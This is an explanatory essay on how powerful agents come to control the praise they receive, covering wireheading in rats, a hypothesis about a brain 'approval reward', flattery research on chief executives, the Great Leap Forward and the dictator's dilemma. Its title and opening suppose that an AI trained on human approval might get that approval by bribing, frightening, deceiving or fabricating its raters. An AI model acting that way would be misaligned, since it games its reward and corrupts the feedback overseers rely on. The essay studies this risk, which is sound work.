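# Manufactured approval: how powerful agents come to control the praise they receive, and whether AI would do the same

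## The desire for approval and the points at which it can be controlled

Manufactured approval is praise or esteem that someone obtains by controlling the people who give it or the channel it comes through. A chief executive whose staff laugh at every joke has a little of it, and a dictator whose portrait hangs in every shop has a great deal. Most people want others to think well of them, and most of the time they can only achieve this by behaving in ways that others like. An agent with enough power can also pay people to praise it, frighten them into praising it, shape what they hear about it, or arrange to see nothing but praise. Historians, psychologists and political scientists have studied parts of this process in humans. Artificial intelligence researchers have a newer reason to care, because developers train many AI systems on human approval, and a capable enough system might get that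 approval by the same means.

### Reward signals

Brains and many AI systems learn from a reward signal, a quantity that represents how well things are going and so shapes what the system wants. In an animal, eating when hungry raises the signal and pain lowers it. The reward in this sense is the signal inside the brain, not the food that triggers it, and either can occur without the other.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported on rats that could press a lever to send a brief pulse of current into the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain. The lever gave no food or water, but the rats pressed it continually, at a rate comparable to the one natural rewards produce, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. In Olds's later work, some rats kept pressing for 24 hours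 without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour (more than once a second), according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

AI researchers call this wireheading, which means obtaining a reward signal by acting on the signal or its source instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The rat with the electrode acts on the signal directly. A person who surrounds himself with paid admirers acts on the source, and doesn't do the things that would have made people admire him without being paid.

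### Approval Reward

The approval drive is an innate tendency to find it rewarding when others think well of us and painful when they think ill of us. Steven Byrnes, who studies how future brain-like AI might be made safe, has given the most detailed account of how such a drive could work. He calls the relevant part of the brain's reward function Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he describes the central case as two people paying attention to each other. When Ann talks with Zoe, Ann feels good if Zoe seems to feel good, and bad if Zoe seems to feel bad.

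*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) describes a problem that any account of the desire for approval must solve. On Byrnes's view, the hypothalamus and brainstem issue the innate rewards, and genes specify their wiring. But no gene can specify the concept "Zoe is pleased with me". Ann learns that concept during her life, and it exists in her cortex as one unlabelled pattern of activity among a vast number, so something has to connect that pattern to the reward.

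Byrnes's solution, roughly, is that the brainstem contains crude detectors for other people, which react to faces, voices, a way of walking, or eye contact. When one fires, it switches on a signal that means "this is a person". Learned associations can switch on the same signal when Ann only thinks of someone. For a fraction of a second, the signal turns her attention away from her own bodily sensations, so any feeling active in her cortex is one she associates with Zoe. The brainstem and hypothalamus can then treat that feeling as Zoe's. If it is pleasure, and Ann's brain classes Zoe as a friend, Ann gets a positive reward. Displeasure produces a negative one. Ann's own bodily arousal scales the result up or down, depending on how much seems to be at stake in the encounter.

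So far this explains why Ann likes Zoe to be happy, but not why she wants Zoe's approval. The detectors react most strongly when someone looks Ann in the eye, turns to face her or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is almost always thinking about Ann. So over thousands of such moments, Ann comes to want Zoe to feel pleasure when she thinks of Ann.

Byrnes also uses this to separate approval from sympathy. *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the rewards from this circuit by whether Ann sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about her. Sympathy Reward makes Ann want her friend to be happy, whatever the friend is thinking about. Approval Reward makes her want the friend to be happy with *her*. With an enemy, the rewards reverse, and Ann enjoys their suffering or wants to pick a fight. Sympathy and approval can also conflict. Sympathy Reward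 alone would give Ann some reason to slip a harmless mood-lifting drug into an unhappy friend's tea, but Approval Reward discourages this, and Byrnes thinks it usually prevails.

Some people's approval matters more than others'. Byrnes first thought that praise from Zoe would matter to Ann to the extent that Ann admired Zoe, but he now thinks it depends on how high the stakes feel to Ann in dealing with her. Admiration and stakes often go together, since a snub from someone admired is a real loss, but a compliment from a boss whom Ann only mildly admires can still make her day. Byrnes reports that his nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolised him. If the revised view is right, the approval of most people the powerful meet should have rather little effect on them, because hardly anyone around them can do much to their lives. The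 approval of a general who might lead a coup should affect them more.

### From imagined approval to pride

A thought alone can trigger Approval Reward, even when the other person is absent. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is puzzled by an important person's remark and realises an hour later that it was a compliment. The pleasure comes at the moment of that realisation.

He uses the example of a spider to explain why brains might work this way. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for one hidden behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider produced a negative reward, a person could feel better by closing her eyes, even though the spider could still bite her. So the brain needs predictors that trigger the negative reward whenever a situation resembles the dangerous one, even if only in thought. The same arrangement, applied to other people's opinions,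 lets a person get a small reward from imagining how a friend would react.

Byrnes thinks pride is largely the enjoyment of imagined approval. A person saving for a car gives up pleasures now, but she also enjoys thinking of herself as someone who saves, and very likely tells her friends about it. He holds that the imagined audience keeps people following norms when nobody is watching. That would make pride a partial safeguard against manufactured approval, though whether it survives extreme power is an open question. Adam Smith thought that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, but the safeguard is weakened because people choose the audience they imagine.

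### How much of this is known

The circuit is a hypothesis. Nobody has identified the cells that would mark someone as friend or enemy, and Byrnes says he does not know where they are. He is confident about the person-detectors and the learned predictors, but calls the specific social circuits built from them speculative and "oversimplified at best". A version titled *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026) still has the word "sketch" in its title. The hypothesis also leads him to predict that people with weak arousal responses will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he says he has not checked this.

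There is direct evidence that praise is rewarding. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned the brains of 19 people on two days. On one day, the participants picked cards and won small sums of money. They then filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves to a video camera, believing that strangers would form an impression of them. On the other day, they read what the strangers had supposedly thought. Good impressions activated the striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards, and the active areas overlapped with those for money. The National Institute for Physiological Sciences, in *Praise = money?* (2008), connected the result with an old idea from social psychology, that people do good deeds for approval much as they work for a salary.

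Overlap on a scan does not prove that money and praise activate the same neurons, since two separate populations could sit side by side. Wake and Izuma (2017) tested this by reanalysing the 2008 data in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*. They trained a program to tell high winnings from no winnings by the pattern of activity in the left caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, and then gave it the scans from the praise experiment. It told high praise from no praise 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is evidence of a shared code, though a faint one, and they found no significant similarity between the two patterns in the left putamen, a neighbouring part of the striatum. The review *Seven computations of the social brain* also cites an experiment in which money and social rewards produced common activity while people waited for them but different activity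 once they arrived. It seems safe to say that praise engages the brain's reward system, but not yet that the brain treats praise exactly like money.

The strangers' opinions in the 2008 experiment were fake, so the participants' brains were responding to esteem that no one felt for them. The experimenters had chosen the words in advance so that every participant would receive the same praise, and Wake and Izuma describe this procedure openly.

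### The loop, and where power enters

Between what an agent does and the reward it gets from other people's approval lie several steps:

*conduct → what others know of it → what they feel about it → what they express → what the agent perceives → reward*

The reward then shapes the agent's later conduct, which closes the loop. When every link works, the agent can get more reward only by acting in ways that people like when they know the facts. But the reward depends directly on only the last link. Byrnes makes this point about sympathy, which responds to how another person *seems* to be doing and so may not match how they are actually doing. The same is true of approval. He also notes that people can manipulate anyone who cares about their feelings, if they can fake those feelings well enough. Flattery, which is praise given to gain something from the person praised, exploits this vulnerability.

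Paying or frightening people changes what they express. A manager who decides who works weekends asks her staff, at a meeting, whether they like the new rota. They say they do because they are afraid of her, but their opinion of it hasn't changed. She may never have threatened anyone or even noticed their fear. A café that gives a free slice of cake for a five-star review influences the same point in the loop, using a bribe instead of fear.

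Propaganda works at an earlier point. It is organised communication meant to change what people believe or feel, or to display the sender's power. A head teacher might send out a newsletter that is full of prizes and smiling children but doesn't mention that a third of the teachers resigned over the summer. Parents who read it think well of the school. A secret ballot would expose the manager, because her staff would vote against the rota once they felt safe, but it would only confirm the head teacher's popularity. The parents' approval is sincere but rests on a false picture, so asking them more carefully does not help.

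Fabrication changes what the agent perceives, and it can work without anyone else's opinion. A singer might buy ten thousand fake followers and watch the number on his phone go up. Or an author's assistant might pass on only the admiring letters, either on instructions or out of kindness. The author may then sincerely believe that everyone loves the book, which puts her in much the same position as the volunteers in the scanner.

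The last point of control, after perception, is the reward itself. An agent that acts on the reward directly does what the rats did. A drug that makes its user feel adored would come close to this.

### Why the drive usually supports good conduct

Ordinary people can use all of these methods and sometimes do, but they usually work badly among people of similar power. Bribing everyone whose opinion matters is expensive, and the payments can never stop. People who are threatened threaten back or leave. Lies about oneself are hard to keep up when neighbours compare notes. But someone who helps a neighbour move house only has to do it once, and the neighbour tells others without being paid. Earning approval is generally the easiest way to get it, so even people who want only to be liked end up doing a good deal that is helpful and honest.

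An experiment on charitable giving shows that the desire for approval can affect behaviour, though only slightly. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2009), in *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum*, asked 23 people in a scanner to decide, for each of 78 real charities, whether to donate 500 yen or keep the money. Everyone went through the list twice, once with two observers apparently watching over a video link and once without. They donated 33.3 times on average when watched and 31.3 times when not. The difference came from charities that participants rated as moderately important; they gave to the most important ones and refused the least important ones whether or not they were watched. Of the 22 participants who answered the question, 21 denied that the observers had affected their choices.

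Two extra donations out of 78 is a small effect, but the observers were strangers, played by recorded actors who kept their faces blank throughout, so the participants received no approval. The prospect of approval was enough to change what some of them did, and activity in the ventral striatum was higher before they donated in front of the observers than before they made the same choice alone.

The desire for approval encourages whatever the audience admires, so it can lead to bad behavior even when no one is bribed or deceived. A boy whose friends are impressed by shoplifting, for example, can earn their esteem by shoplifting. The argument from cost therefore holds only if the audience has decent standards as well as roughly equal power.

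When the parties are not equal, forcing approval can become easier than earning it. A ruler who already pays for an army and a police force can frighten a city into cheering at little extra expense. To earn the same cheers, he might have to lower taxes, tolerate honest judges and give up a war he wants to fight, and his power doesn't make those sacrifices any smaller.

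## How power attracts flatterers and what flattery does to judgement

A ruler can lose honest feedback without threatening anyone or asking for praise. He controls promotions, contracts and invitations, and the people who want those things guess what he would like to hear and say it. This can happen even if he wants the truth, and he may be the last person at court to notice.

### Flatterers who imitate friends

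The Greek essayist Plutarch wrote "How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend" (*Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*) around 100 AD. He dedicated it to Philopappus, a patron of the arts descended from the kings of Commagene, in what is now Turkey. Plutarch worries about flatterers of good standing, who win the confidence of powerful men and then influence them for the worse. He has little interest in the hangers-on who praised rich men in return for dinner.

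Trusting people who criticise is not a reliable defence against flattery, because skilled flatterers criticise too. Plutarch writes that they imitate a friend's frankness but apply it to trivial faults. They scold a man for a bad haircut or a neglected horse, but say nothing if he neglects his children. He tells of a senator who announced in front of the emperor Tiberius that free men must speak frankly, and that he would voice a complaint everyone else was afraid to make. The senator then complained that Tiberius worked too hard for his people and didn't look after his health.

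Frankness alone therefore doesn't prove friendship, so Plutarch looks at what is being criticised. A friend criticises a man's real errors, and this hurts, much as Plutarch says honey stings a sore while cleaning it. He adds that criticism carries most force when the speaker leaves out his own grievances. He also suggests that a man test a companion he suspects by pretending to change his mind and condemning something he recently praised. A flatterer will then condemn it too.

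A man who judges critics by the content of their criticism has to know his errors to tell whether anyone is addressing them, but he wanted a critic because he can't see them himself. Plutarch's partial answer is self-examination. He reports that Alexander the Great's need for sleep and desire for women made him doubt the people who called him a god. Someone who keeps his own faults in view will want friends who blame him, though Plutarch thinks few people have the courage to blame a friend.

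### Why an honest employee echoes the boss

Something much like flattery can arise in a firm even when nobody schemes as Plutarch's flatterer does and the boss has no taste for praise. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, derives this effect from an ordinary management problem. A firm wants its employees to work hard at finding things out, but often it can't check their reports against the truth, only against what the boss believes. If a careful employee and a careful boss study the same market, their conclusions should be close, so the firm pays more for reports that are close to the boss's view.

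This gives the employee a reason to work, and also a reason to guess what the boss thinks. Suppose an analyst has to forecast sales. His own evidence, *x*, equals the truth plus some error. The boss has a private opinion, *b*, which also equals the truth plus some error. The analyst has picked up a hint of her opinion, *h*, perhaps from a remark in the lift, and he may have misread it slightly. Since his bonus depends on agreement, he does best to report his best guess of *b*. In a simplified version of the model, where the errors are independent and bell-shaped and nobody had firm expectations beforehand, that guess is a weighted average of his evidence and the hint:

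*report = (1 − k) × x + k × h, where k = (Vx + Vb) / (Vx + Vb + Vh)*

Each *V* is the variance of an error, a standard measure of how large the error tends to be. *Vx* is for the analyst's evidence, *Vb* for the boss's opinion and *Vh* for the analyst's reading of the boss's hint. If all three are equal, *k* is two thirds, so an analyst whose evidence points to 100 units, and who gathers that the boss expects 130, will forecast 120. He may not feel dishonest, since he can tell himself that he has taken her experience into account.

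The formula also implies that *k* rises as the boss's own opinion becomes less reliable. If she is often wrong, good evidence about the market is a poor guide to what she believes, so the analyst has to rely more on the hint and echoes her more, even though she needs correcting more often.

A boss could try to reverse the distortion by subtracting two thirds of her own opinion from the forecast and scaling up the remainder. But this also scales up any error the analyst made in reading her opinion, and with equal variances, her corrected figure has five times the error variance of an honest report. Plutarch's trick of deliberately planting a hint would work better, because she would know what the hint was. If she lets slip that she expects 160 and the forecast comes back at 140, she can calculate that the evidence pointed to 100. The trick would stop working as soon as the staff suspected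 it.

The firm can also pay the analyst a flat salary, but then he gains nothing by agreeing with the boss or by gathering evidence. Prendergast shows that firms may still do best to give up incentive pay, because they get honesty in return. Where they keep it, the desire to conform tends to make decision-making more centralised, which makes sense if bosses learn little by asking. A ruler can't solve the problem with a flat salary, because a courtier's income and perhaps his life would still depend on the ruler's opinion of him.

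In *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, the economist Walter Block (2001) objects that this is mainly a problem for governments. He argues that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, whereas governments get little or no such correction. He is surely right that a dictator can survive more bad decisions than a shopkeeper can, but it is less clear how quickly the market corrects a large company.

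### Why insecure rulers choose weaker advisers

Prendergast's analyst has evidence to suppress, but a dictator may prefer advisers who have none. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in "Dictators and Their Viziers", which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A vizier, or chief minister, is well placed to betray his ruler, and sooner or later a plotter offers him a reward for joining in. Some plots would succeed with his help, and others would fail and get him killed.

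Suppose three in ten plots against a ruler would succeed. A mediocre vizier can't tell which ones, so joining any of them would mean staking his life on a 30% chance, and he stays loyal. A competent vizier turns down the seven that would fail and joins one of the three that would succeed. His ability to judge how strong the ruler's enemies are makes him both valuable as an adviser and dangerous.

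Rewards and threats don't easily keep a clever vizier loyal. He can't be sure the ruler will deliver a promised reward, and the ruler can't punish him if the plot succeeds. So the ruler hires a mediocre man instead, and is more likely to do so the weaker his own position is. A secure ruler can risk a clever vizier because he seldom faces a plot worth joining. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gets a similar result by considering what happens to officials after the ruler falls. A competent official can expect the next ruler to want him, so he has less reason to protect this one.

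These models give a reason to expect a pattern, but they don't measure it. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author of the vizier model calls it a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. If the pattern is real, it worsens the problem in Prendergast's model. A mediocre minister has less evidence of his own to set against the ruler's hints, and he has more to lose by disagreeing if nobody else would give him such a good job.

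### What flattery does to the person flattered

Prendergast's boss could understand why her staff agree with her, but real people are more easily taken in. A 1996 meta-analysis by Randall Gordon pooled 69 studies of ingratiation, the ways people try to make others like them in order to gain something. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) reports that this research fairly consistently finds that praising people or agreeing with them makes them like the flatterer, while boasting about oneself does not. Field studies have also linked ingratiation to better performance ratings and higher pay.

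Most of that research is about how flattery benefits the flatterer, but Park and colleagues studied how it affects the target. They collect several reasons why a chief executive might believe it. People easily spot flattery of others but are less suspicious when they are the target. They search their memories harder for evidence that supports a compliment than for evidence against it. They also trust praise more when several people give it, even though all of those people may want the same favour.

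Much of the flattery isn't strictly false, which makes it harder to detect. One manager told Park and colleagues that he had praised a chief executive for leading the company through a rough patch. He said the whole industry was recovering at the time and that this could have been the main reason for the turnaround, "but I didn't mention that".

For the main study, the researchers sent surveys to the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies with more than $100 million in sales, and 572 replied. They also heard from 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with these chief executives. On average, these directors and managers said that in the past year they had exaggerated the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue 3.64 times and expressed agreement they didn't fully feel 3.31 times. The chief executives' own counts of the compliments they received closely matched these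 reports.

Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing each chief executive's rating of their own judgement and leadership with ratings from the directors and managers. They then followed 451 chief executives who stayed in their jobs and measured how much each company's strategy changed over two years, using its debts, its range of businesses, and its spending on things like research and advertising.

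Chief executives with high social status, especially compared with the people around them, received more flattery, and those who received more were more overconfident. Overconfident chief executives were less likely to change strategy when their companies were doing worse than competitors, and companies that kept their strategies tended to go on doing badly. The associations are modest. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was 0.24, so either one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

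Flattery apparently didn't keep bad news from chief executives. Park and colleagues counted how often each executive had heard from coworkers about poor results, competitors' gains or problems in carrying out the strategy, and found no significant relation between these counts and flattery. They think flattery changed how executives interpreted the news, leading them to blame the industry, or the managers who had carried out the strategy, instead of the strategy itself. The study didn't observe that reasoning directly, but if Park and colleagues are right, a leader can receive accurate reports and still misjudge his situation because people flatter him.

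Flattery wasn't assigned at random, so the causation could run the other way, since confident people may invite compliments. Park and colleagues checked this in 313 cases by controlling for the chief executive's earlier overconfidence and, separately, for narcissism, and the results held. This makes reverse causation less likely, though something they didn't measure could still explain both the flattery and the overconfidence. They also estimate that, in a poorly performing company, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery (from average to roughly the top sixth) eventually raises the chief executive's chance of dismissal by 64%. This figure deserves less weight than the main results because it comes from a chain of estimated steps, from flattery to overconfidence to strategy to performance to dismissal. If it is roughly right, companies do correct the problem, as Block expects, but only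 after years of bad results.

Most of the potential flatterers in the study were directors, or managers at other companies, rather than subordinates. They wanted things like a recommendation for a board seat. A chief executive who got rid of every yes-man on her own staff would still have heard from these people. Praise is not good evidence of loyalty, either. The Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned* describes later research by Westphal and colleagues in which managers who flattered a chief executive sometimes also disparaged him or her to journalists.

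### What everyone else notices

Onlookers are much harder to fool. In *Too Naïve to Lead* (2023), Rogers, Sezer and Klein began by surveying 105 working people in Singapore, 72 of whom had seen a colleague flatter their boss. Of those 72, 39% thought the boss didn't realise the flatterer wanted something, and 39% had seen the boss do the flatterer a favour, often a pay rise or help with a promotion.

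They then ran seven studies of how such favours look to others. In one, 181 academics read about a PhD student who flatters a senior professor and asks for help in getting a job. Those who read that the professor agreed rated him as more naive than the others did, at 2.44 against 1.91 on a seven-point scale. They also thought him less competent and academia less fair, though they thought him nicer. In another study, 124 business students described their own bosses rather than a stranger, and they did not rate the ones who rewarded flatterers as any warmer.

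Among 802 employees who imagined their boss doing someone a favour, a favour for a nephew made the boss look less competent and the organisation less fair, much as a favour for a flatterer did. But only the favour for the flatterer made the boss look clearly more naive. In another study, with 317 employees, some imagined that the boss had seen through the flattery and said so before granting the favour. They rated this boss almost as naive (4.01) as others rated a boss who seemed to believe the compliments (4.12). Refusing the favour lowered the naivety rating much more.

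People who lost out to a flatterer were also slightly less willing to work with the evaluator again. In an online job with 464 participants, some lost a chance of promotion because an evaluator had nominated a flatterer. They volunteered for an average of 6.93 out of ten further studies with that evaluator, compared with 8.45 when the evaluator had turned the flatterer down. When favouring the flatterer did not hurt their own chances, participants volunteered about as often whether or not the evaluator did so.

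These shifts are small, several were responses to imaginary scenes, and Rogers and colleagues don't know how long they last. But they suggest that flattery does harm beyond making leaders overconfident. People who would rather not flatter become less committed to a leader who rewards it, and if they leave, flatterers will make up more of those who remain. Nobody has tested that last step. The leader is unlikely to hear about any of this, because people who think she has fallen for flattery have little to gain by telling her.

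### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of China's Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country rapidly and merge its farms into huge communes. He expected the communes to grow far more grain, and local officials reported that they had. When Mao visited Xushui county that August, he asked what the peasants would do with their surplus. The government was also counting on a surplus. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) describes how unrealistic hopes for collective farming encouraged the government to move agricultural resources into industry and take too much grain from the peasants, who were then too hungry to work well. The harvest collapsed, and by common estimates more than thirty million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961.

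The exaggerated reports were deadly because the state raised its demands for grain to match them. Suppose a commune harvests 1,000 tonnes and the state takes 30%, which leaves 700. If an official reports a harvest of 2,000 tonnes instead, the state takes 600, and the commune has only 400 left to eat, feed its animals and sow.

The Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957 had purged people whose political loyalty the party doubted. The local officials who survived it had reason to be afraid, and they could demonstrate their loyalty by reporting spectacular harvests. Some officials could also hope for promotion. *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley 2011) sets out an argument by the economists James Kung and Shuo Chen, who studied the party ranks of the officials who governed the provinces. The top rank was the Politburo, with about twenty members, followed by the full members of the Central Committee and then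 its alternate members. Most of the Politburo had founded the party or fought in its early wars, so a full member without that history could hardly expect to rise further. An alternate member could still become a full member, which brought much more status and privilege. If ambition mattered, alternate members should therefore have demanded more from their provinces than full members did.

Kung and Chen found that excess procurement, the grain taken beyond a normal share, was about 3% higher in provinces under alternate members than in those under full members. They associate this difference with about 1.1 additional deaths per thousand people. Provinces differ in many other ways, so Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared only officials who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members, who should have been similar in most respects apart from their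 rank. The gap in procurement was far wider among them, which fits the idea that officials tried hardest when promotion was closest.

Kung and Chen estimate that political rank explains only about 17% of the excess death rate. Another explanation, which doesn't involve flattery, is that the state based its quotas on earlier harvests and was slow to reduce them when output fell. Such a system would take too much from the regions that usually grew the most, and death rates were in fact higher where food production per person was higher. Both explanations could be true, since false reports could have pushed the quotas up and a slow bureaucracy could have kept them there.

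The chief executives in Park and colleagues' study heard plenty of bad news and apparently discounted it. Mao's ambitious officials falsified the reports themselves and backed up the figures by delivering other people's food, which was in effect a form of flattery. A sceptical ruler might have doubted a boastful telegram, but full granaries were much harder to doubt. Public praise of Mao also had separate political uses, which belong with the study of leader cults.

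### Machiavelli's remedy

Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official who had watched several courts up close, wrote *The Prince* around 1513. In chapter 23, he argues that a prince can protect himself from flatterers only if people know that the truth will not offend him. But if anyone may tell him the truth, he loses their respect. Machiavelli therefore advises him to choose a few wise men and allow only them to speak freely, and only about what he asks. He should ask them about everything, listen patiently, and show anger if he finds that someone has held back. Then he should decide alone and stick to his decision.

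Parts of this advice are sensible. Machiavelli sees that people say what they are rewarded for saying, and he tries to reward candour. Deciding in private also makes it harder for advisers to pick up hints about what the prince already thinks, and in Prendergast's model an analyst without a usable hint reports his own evidence. Park and colleagues also found some support for the habit of asking. Chief executives who more often sought strategic advice from people who were not their friends changed strategy more. But those chief executives chose to ask, so they may already have been open to changing course.

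The prince still has to choose the wise men, using judgement that flattery may have damaged. He could pick a flatterer who pretends to be frank, like Plutarch's senator. If he is insecure, he also has a motive to pass over the ablest candidates, as Egorov and Sonin describe, because the people who can best judge his weaknesses can also best exploit them. Machiavelli partly admits the problem when he says that a prince who is not wise himself cannot get good advice, unless he happens to put himself entirely in the hands of one very able man, who would soon take his state from him.

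Limiting the advisers to the prince's own questions also means he is unlikely to hear about dangers he hasn't thought of. If Mao had asked a trusted adviser how to store the surplus grain, an honest answer to that question would not have told him that there was no surplus.

The most serious weakness is that the prince can withdraw the permission after people have used it. In early 1957, during the Hundred Flowers Campaign, Mao encouraged intellectuals to criticise the party. Many did, and within months the party was punishing them for it in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. At a party conference at Lushan in July 1959, after the famine had begun, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the failures of the Great Leap in a private letter to Mao. Peng was an old and senior comrade, close to the sort of adviser Machiavelli has in mind. Mao circulated the letter, denounced him and removed him from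 his post. A new hunt for "rightists" followed, which gave officials across China another reason to report good news.

A ruler can't undo that lesson by announcing that he welcomes criticism, because people judge by what happened to the last critic. Candour is safer for advisers he can't punish, such as judges with secure tenure or directors who don't need his favour. To have advisers like that, he must give up some of his power over them.

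## Why rulers compel praise and why it escalates

Few rulers give up that kind of power, and many use it to get praise from people who would otherwise have said nothing. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view one does not hold because of social or political pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he distinguishes what people would say if nothing depended on it from what they say when others are listening. A shopkeeper who hangs up the president's portrait to keep the inspectors away has falsified his preference. He has also put pressure on the shopkeeper next door to do the same, because a bare wall now stands out more.

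### What a threat does to praise

Suppose a ruler governs a town of 1,000 adults. Half support him, but he can't tell which half. If he leaves people alone, 90% of his supporters praise him, and so do 20% of his opponents, perhaps because they want something. If he punishes silence, 99% of his supporters and 95% of his opponents praise him. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is similar for any threat that frightens most opponents into praising him.

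| | Without threats | Under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who praise him | 450 | 495 |
| Opponents who praise him | 100 | 475 |
| Total who praise him | 550 | 970 |
| Chance that someone who praises him is a supporter | 82% | 51% |

The threat gets the ruler almost twice as much praise, but he learns almost nothing from that praise. Before anyone speaks, each person has a 50% chance of being a supporter. If someone praises him under threat, that chance rises to 51%.

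The ruler still learns something from silence, since 25 of the 30 people who keep quiet under threat are opponents. But he has identified only 25 of his 500 opponents, compared with 400 when he left people alone. Those 25 are brave or careless, since a careful plotter would cheer with everyone else.

The threat also hides changes over time. If his support fell from 50% to 20%, the share of people praising him would drop from 55% to 34% in the town without threats. In the frightened town, it would drop from 97% to just under 96%.

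### The dictator's dilemma

The more a ruler threatens people, the more they hide what they think, so he knows less about who might overthrow him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described this problem in 1998, and political scientists call it the dictator's dilemma. Wintrobe concluded that rulers have more reason to be afraid as they become more powerful.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) begins with the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. In 1968 he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia from a balcony in Bucharest, and tens of thousands of people cheered. In December 1989, during unrest in the city of Timișoara, he spoke in the same square to a crowd that party officials had hurriedly assembled. This time people jeered, and film of the speech shows his shock. He and his wife were executed four days later.

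Kuran's work helps explain how a crowd can turn so quickly. Suppose one man in the square will boo whatever happens. One woman will boo if she hears one other person booing, someone else will boo after hearing two, and so on through the crowd. Soon everyone is booing. But if that woman were slightly more timid and needed to hear two people first, the man would boo alone and the police would take him away. People in the two crowds hold nearly the same opinions, and neither the dictator nor the crowd can tell beforehand which kind it is.

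It doesn't follow that repression always makes a ruler less safe, because he can also use his police to stop a revolt. Gehlbach and colleagues built a model that includes both effects. In it, the public always appears to support a popular ruler. It appears to support an unpopular one with probability *q*, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. If *p* was the chance that the ruler was popular before anyone heard from the public, the chance after a show of support is:

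*p / (p + (1 − p) × q)*

Suppose *p* is 40%, and the opposition will revolt if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the ruler is unpopular. Under a mild regime, where *q* is 25%, a show of support lowers the chance that he is unpopular to 27%. The opposition doesn't revolt, and the ruler doesn't need to call out his forces.

Under a harsher regime, where *q* is 50%, the chance that the support is real rises to only 57%, and the opposition is willing to revolt. Calling out his forces would always save the ruler, but if doing so would lose him half of what power is worth to him, he does better to gamble that the support is real. He then loses power 43% of the time. Ceaușescu arguably mistook false support for real support in this way.

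Under a very repressive regime, where *q* is 90%, a show of support leaves the chance at 43%, barely above where it started. But this ruler already has a large police force, so he can deploy it cheaply and does so every time. He is safe, but he never learns whether he needed the police. So the ruler in the most danger is one who has frightened people enough to make their praise unreliable but can't cheaply put down a revolt.

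Gehlbach and colleagues also find that elections with some real competition can help the ruler. If the opposition believes he could have lost, his victory discourages it from revolting, even though he sometimes wins by fraud.

Sometimes a ruler wants honest opinions and still can't get them. The political scientist Xavier Márquez gives an example in *Stalin as Reviewer #2* (2018). In 1949 the Georgian linguist Arnold Chikobava persuaded Stalin that the official Soviet theory of language was wrong. Stalin edited Chikobava's article line by line for the newspaper *Pravda* and called for a free discussion. At first, some linguists attacked the old theory and others defended it. After Stalin published his own view, linguists sent *Pravda* express telegrams to withdraw or correct their articles, and one wrote, "I beg you not to publish my article on the linguistic question". The historian Ethan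 Pollock argues that Stalin really wanted criticism, because he wanted Soviet science to advance. But nobody could safely disagree once they knew what he thought.

### Trying to measure feigned support

Researchers who study public opinion in autocracies, like dictators themselves, have trouble telling whether people's stated approval is sincere. In 2024, between 85% and 87% of Russians polled by the Levada Center said they generally approved of Vladimir Putin, according to the Russian investigative outlet IStories (2024). Some may have been afraid to give a different answer.

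A list experiment lets people answer without revealing their own opinion. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. They show one group a list of, say, three politicians and ask how many of them each person supports, but not which ones. They show the other group the same list with Putin added. If the first group supports 1.1 politicians on average and the second 1.9, then about 80% of people support Putin. Someone who answers "two" hasn't revealed whether they support Putin. The protection fails for someone who supports nobody on the list, because an answer of zero reveals it.

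Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, ran several of these experiments in early 2015. They estimated that about 80% of Russians supported Putin, within ten percentage points of the share who said so when asked directly. On that evidence, most people who said they supported him weren't lying.

The same team ran further experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues describe the results as ambiguous. Taken at face value, the results implied that Putin was 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls suggested. But the team also ran placebo experiments, which test whether the method gives the right answer when people have no reason to lie. Suppose 60% of people say openly that they like some harmless public figure, but a list experiment gives 48%. Fear can't explain the 12-point gap, but people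 may count less carefully when a list is longer, or like someone less when a more appealing name is nearby.

The team calls this artificial deflation and found signs of it in its own results. It concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. The experiments that seemed to show hidden opposition may therefore mainly reflect a flaw in the method.

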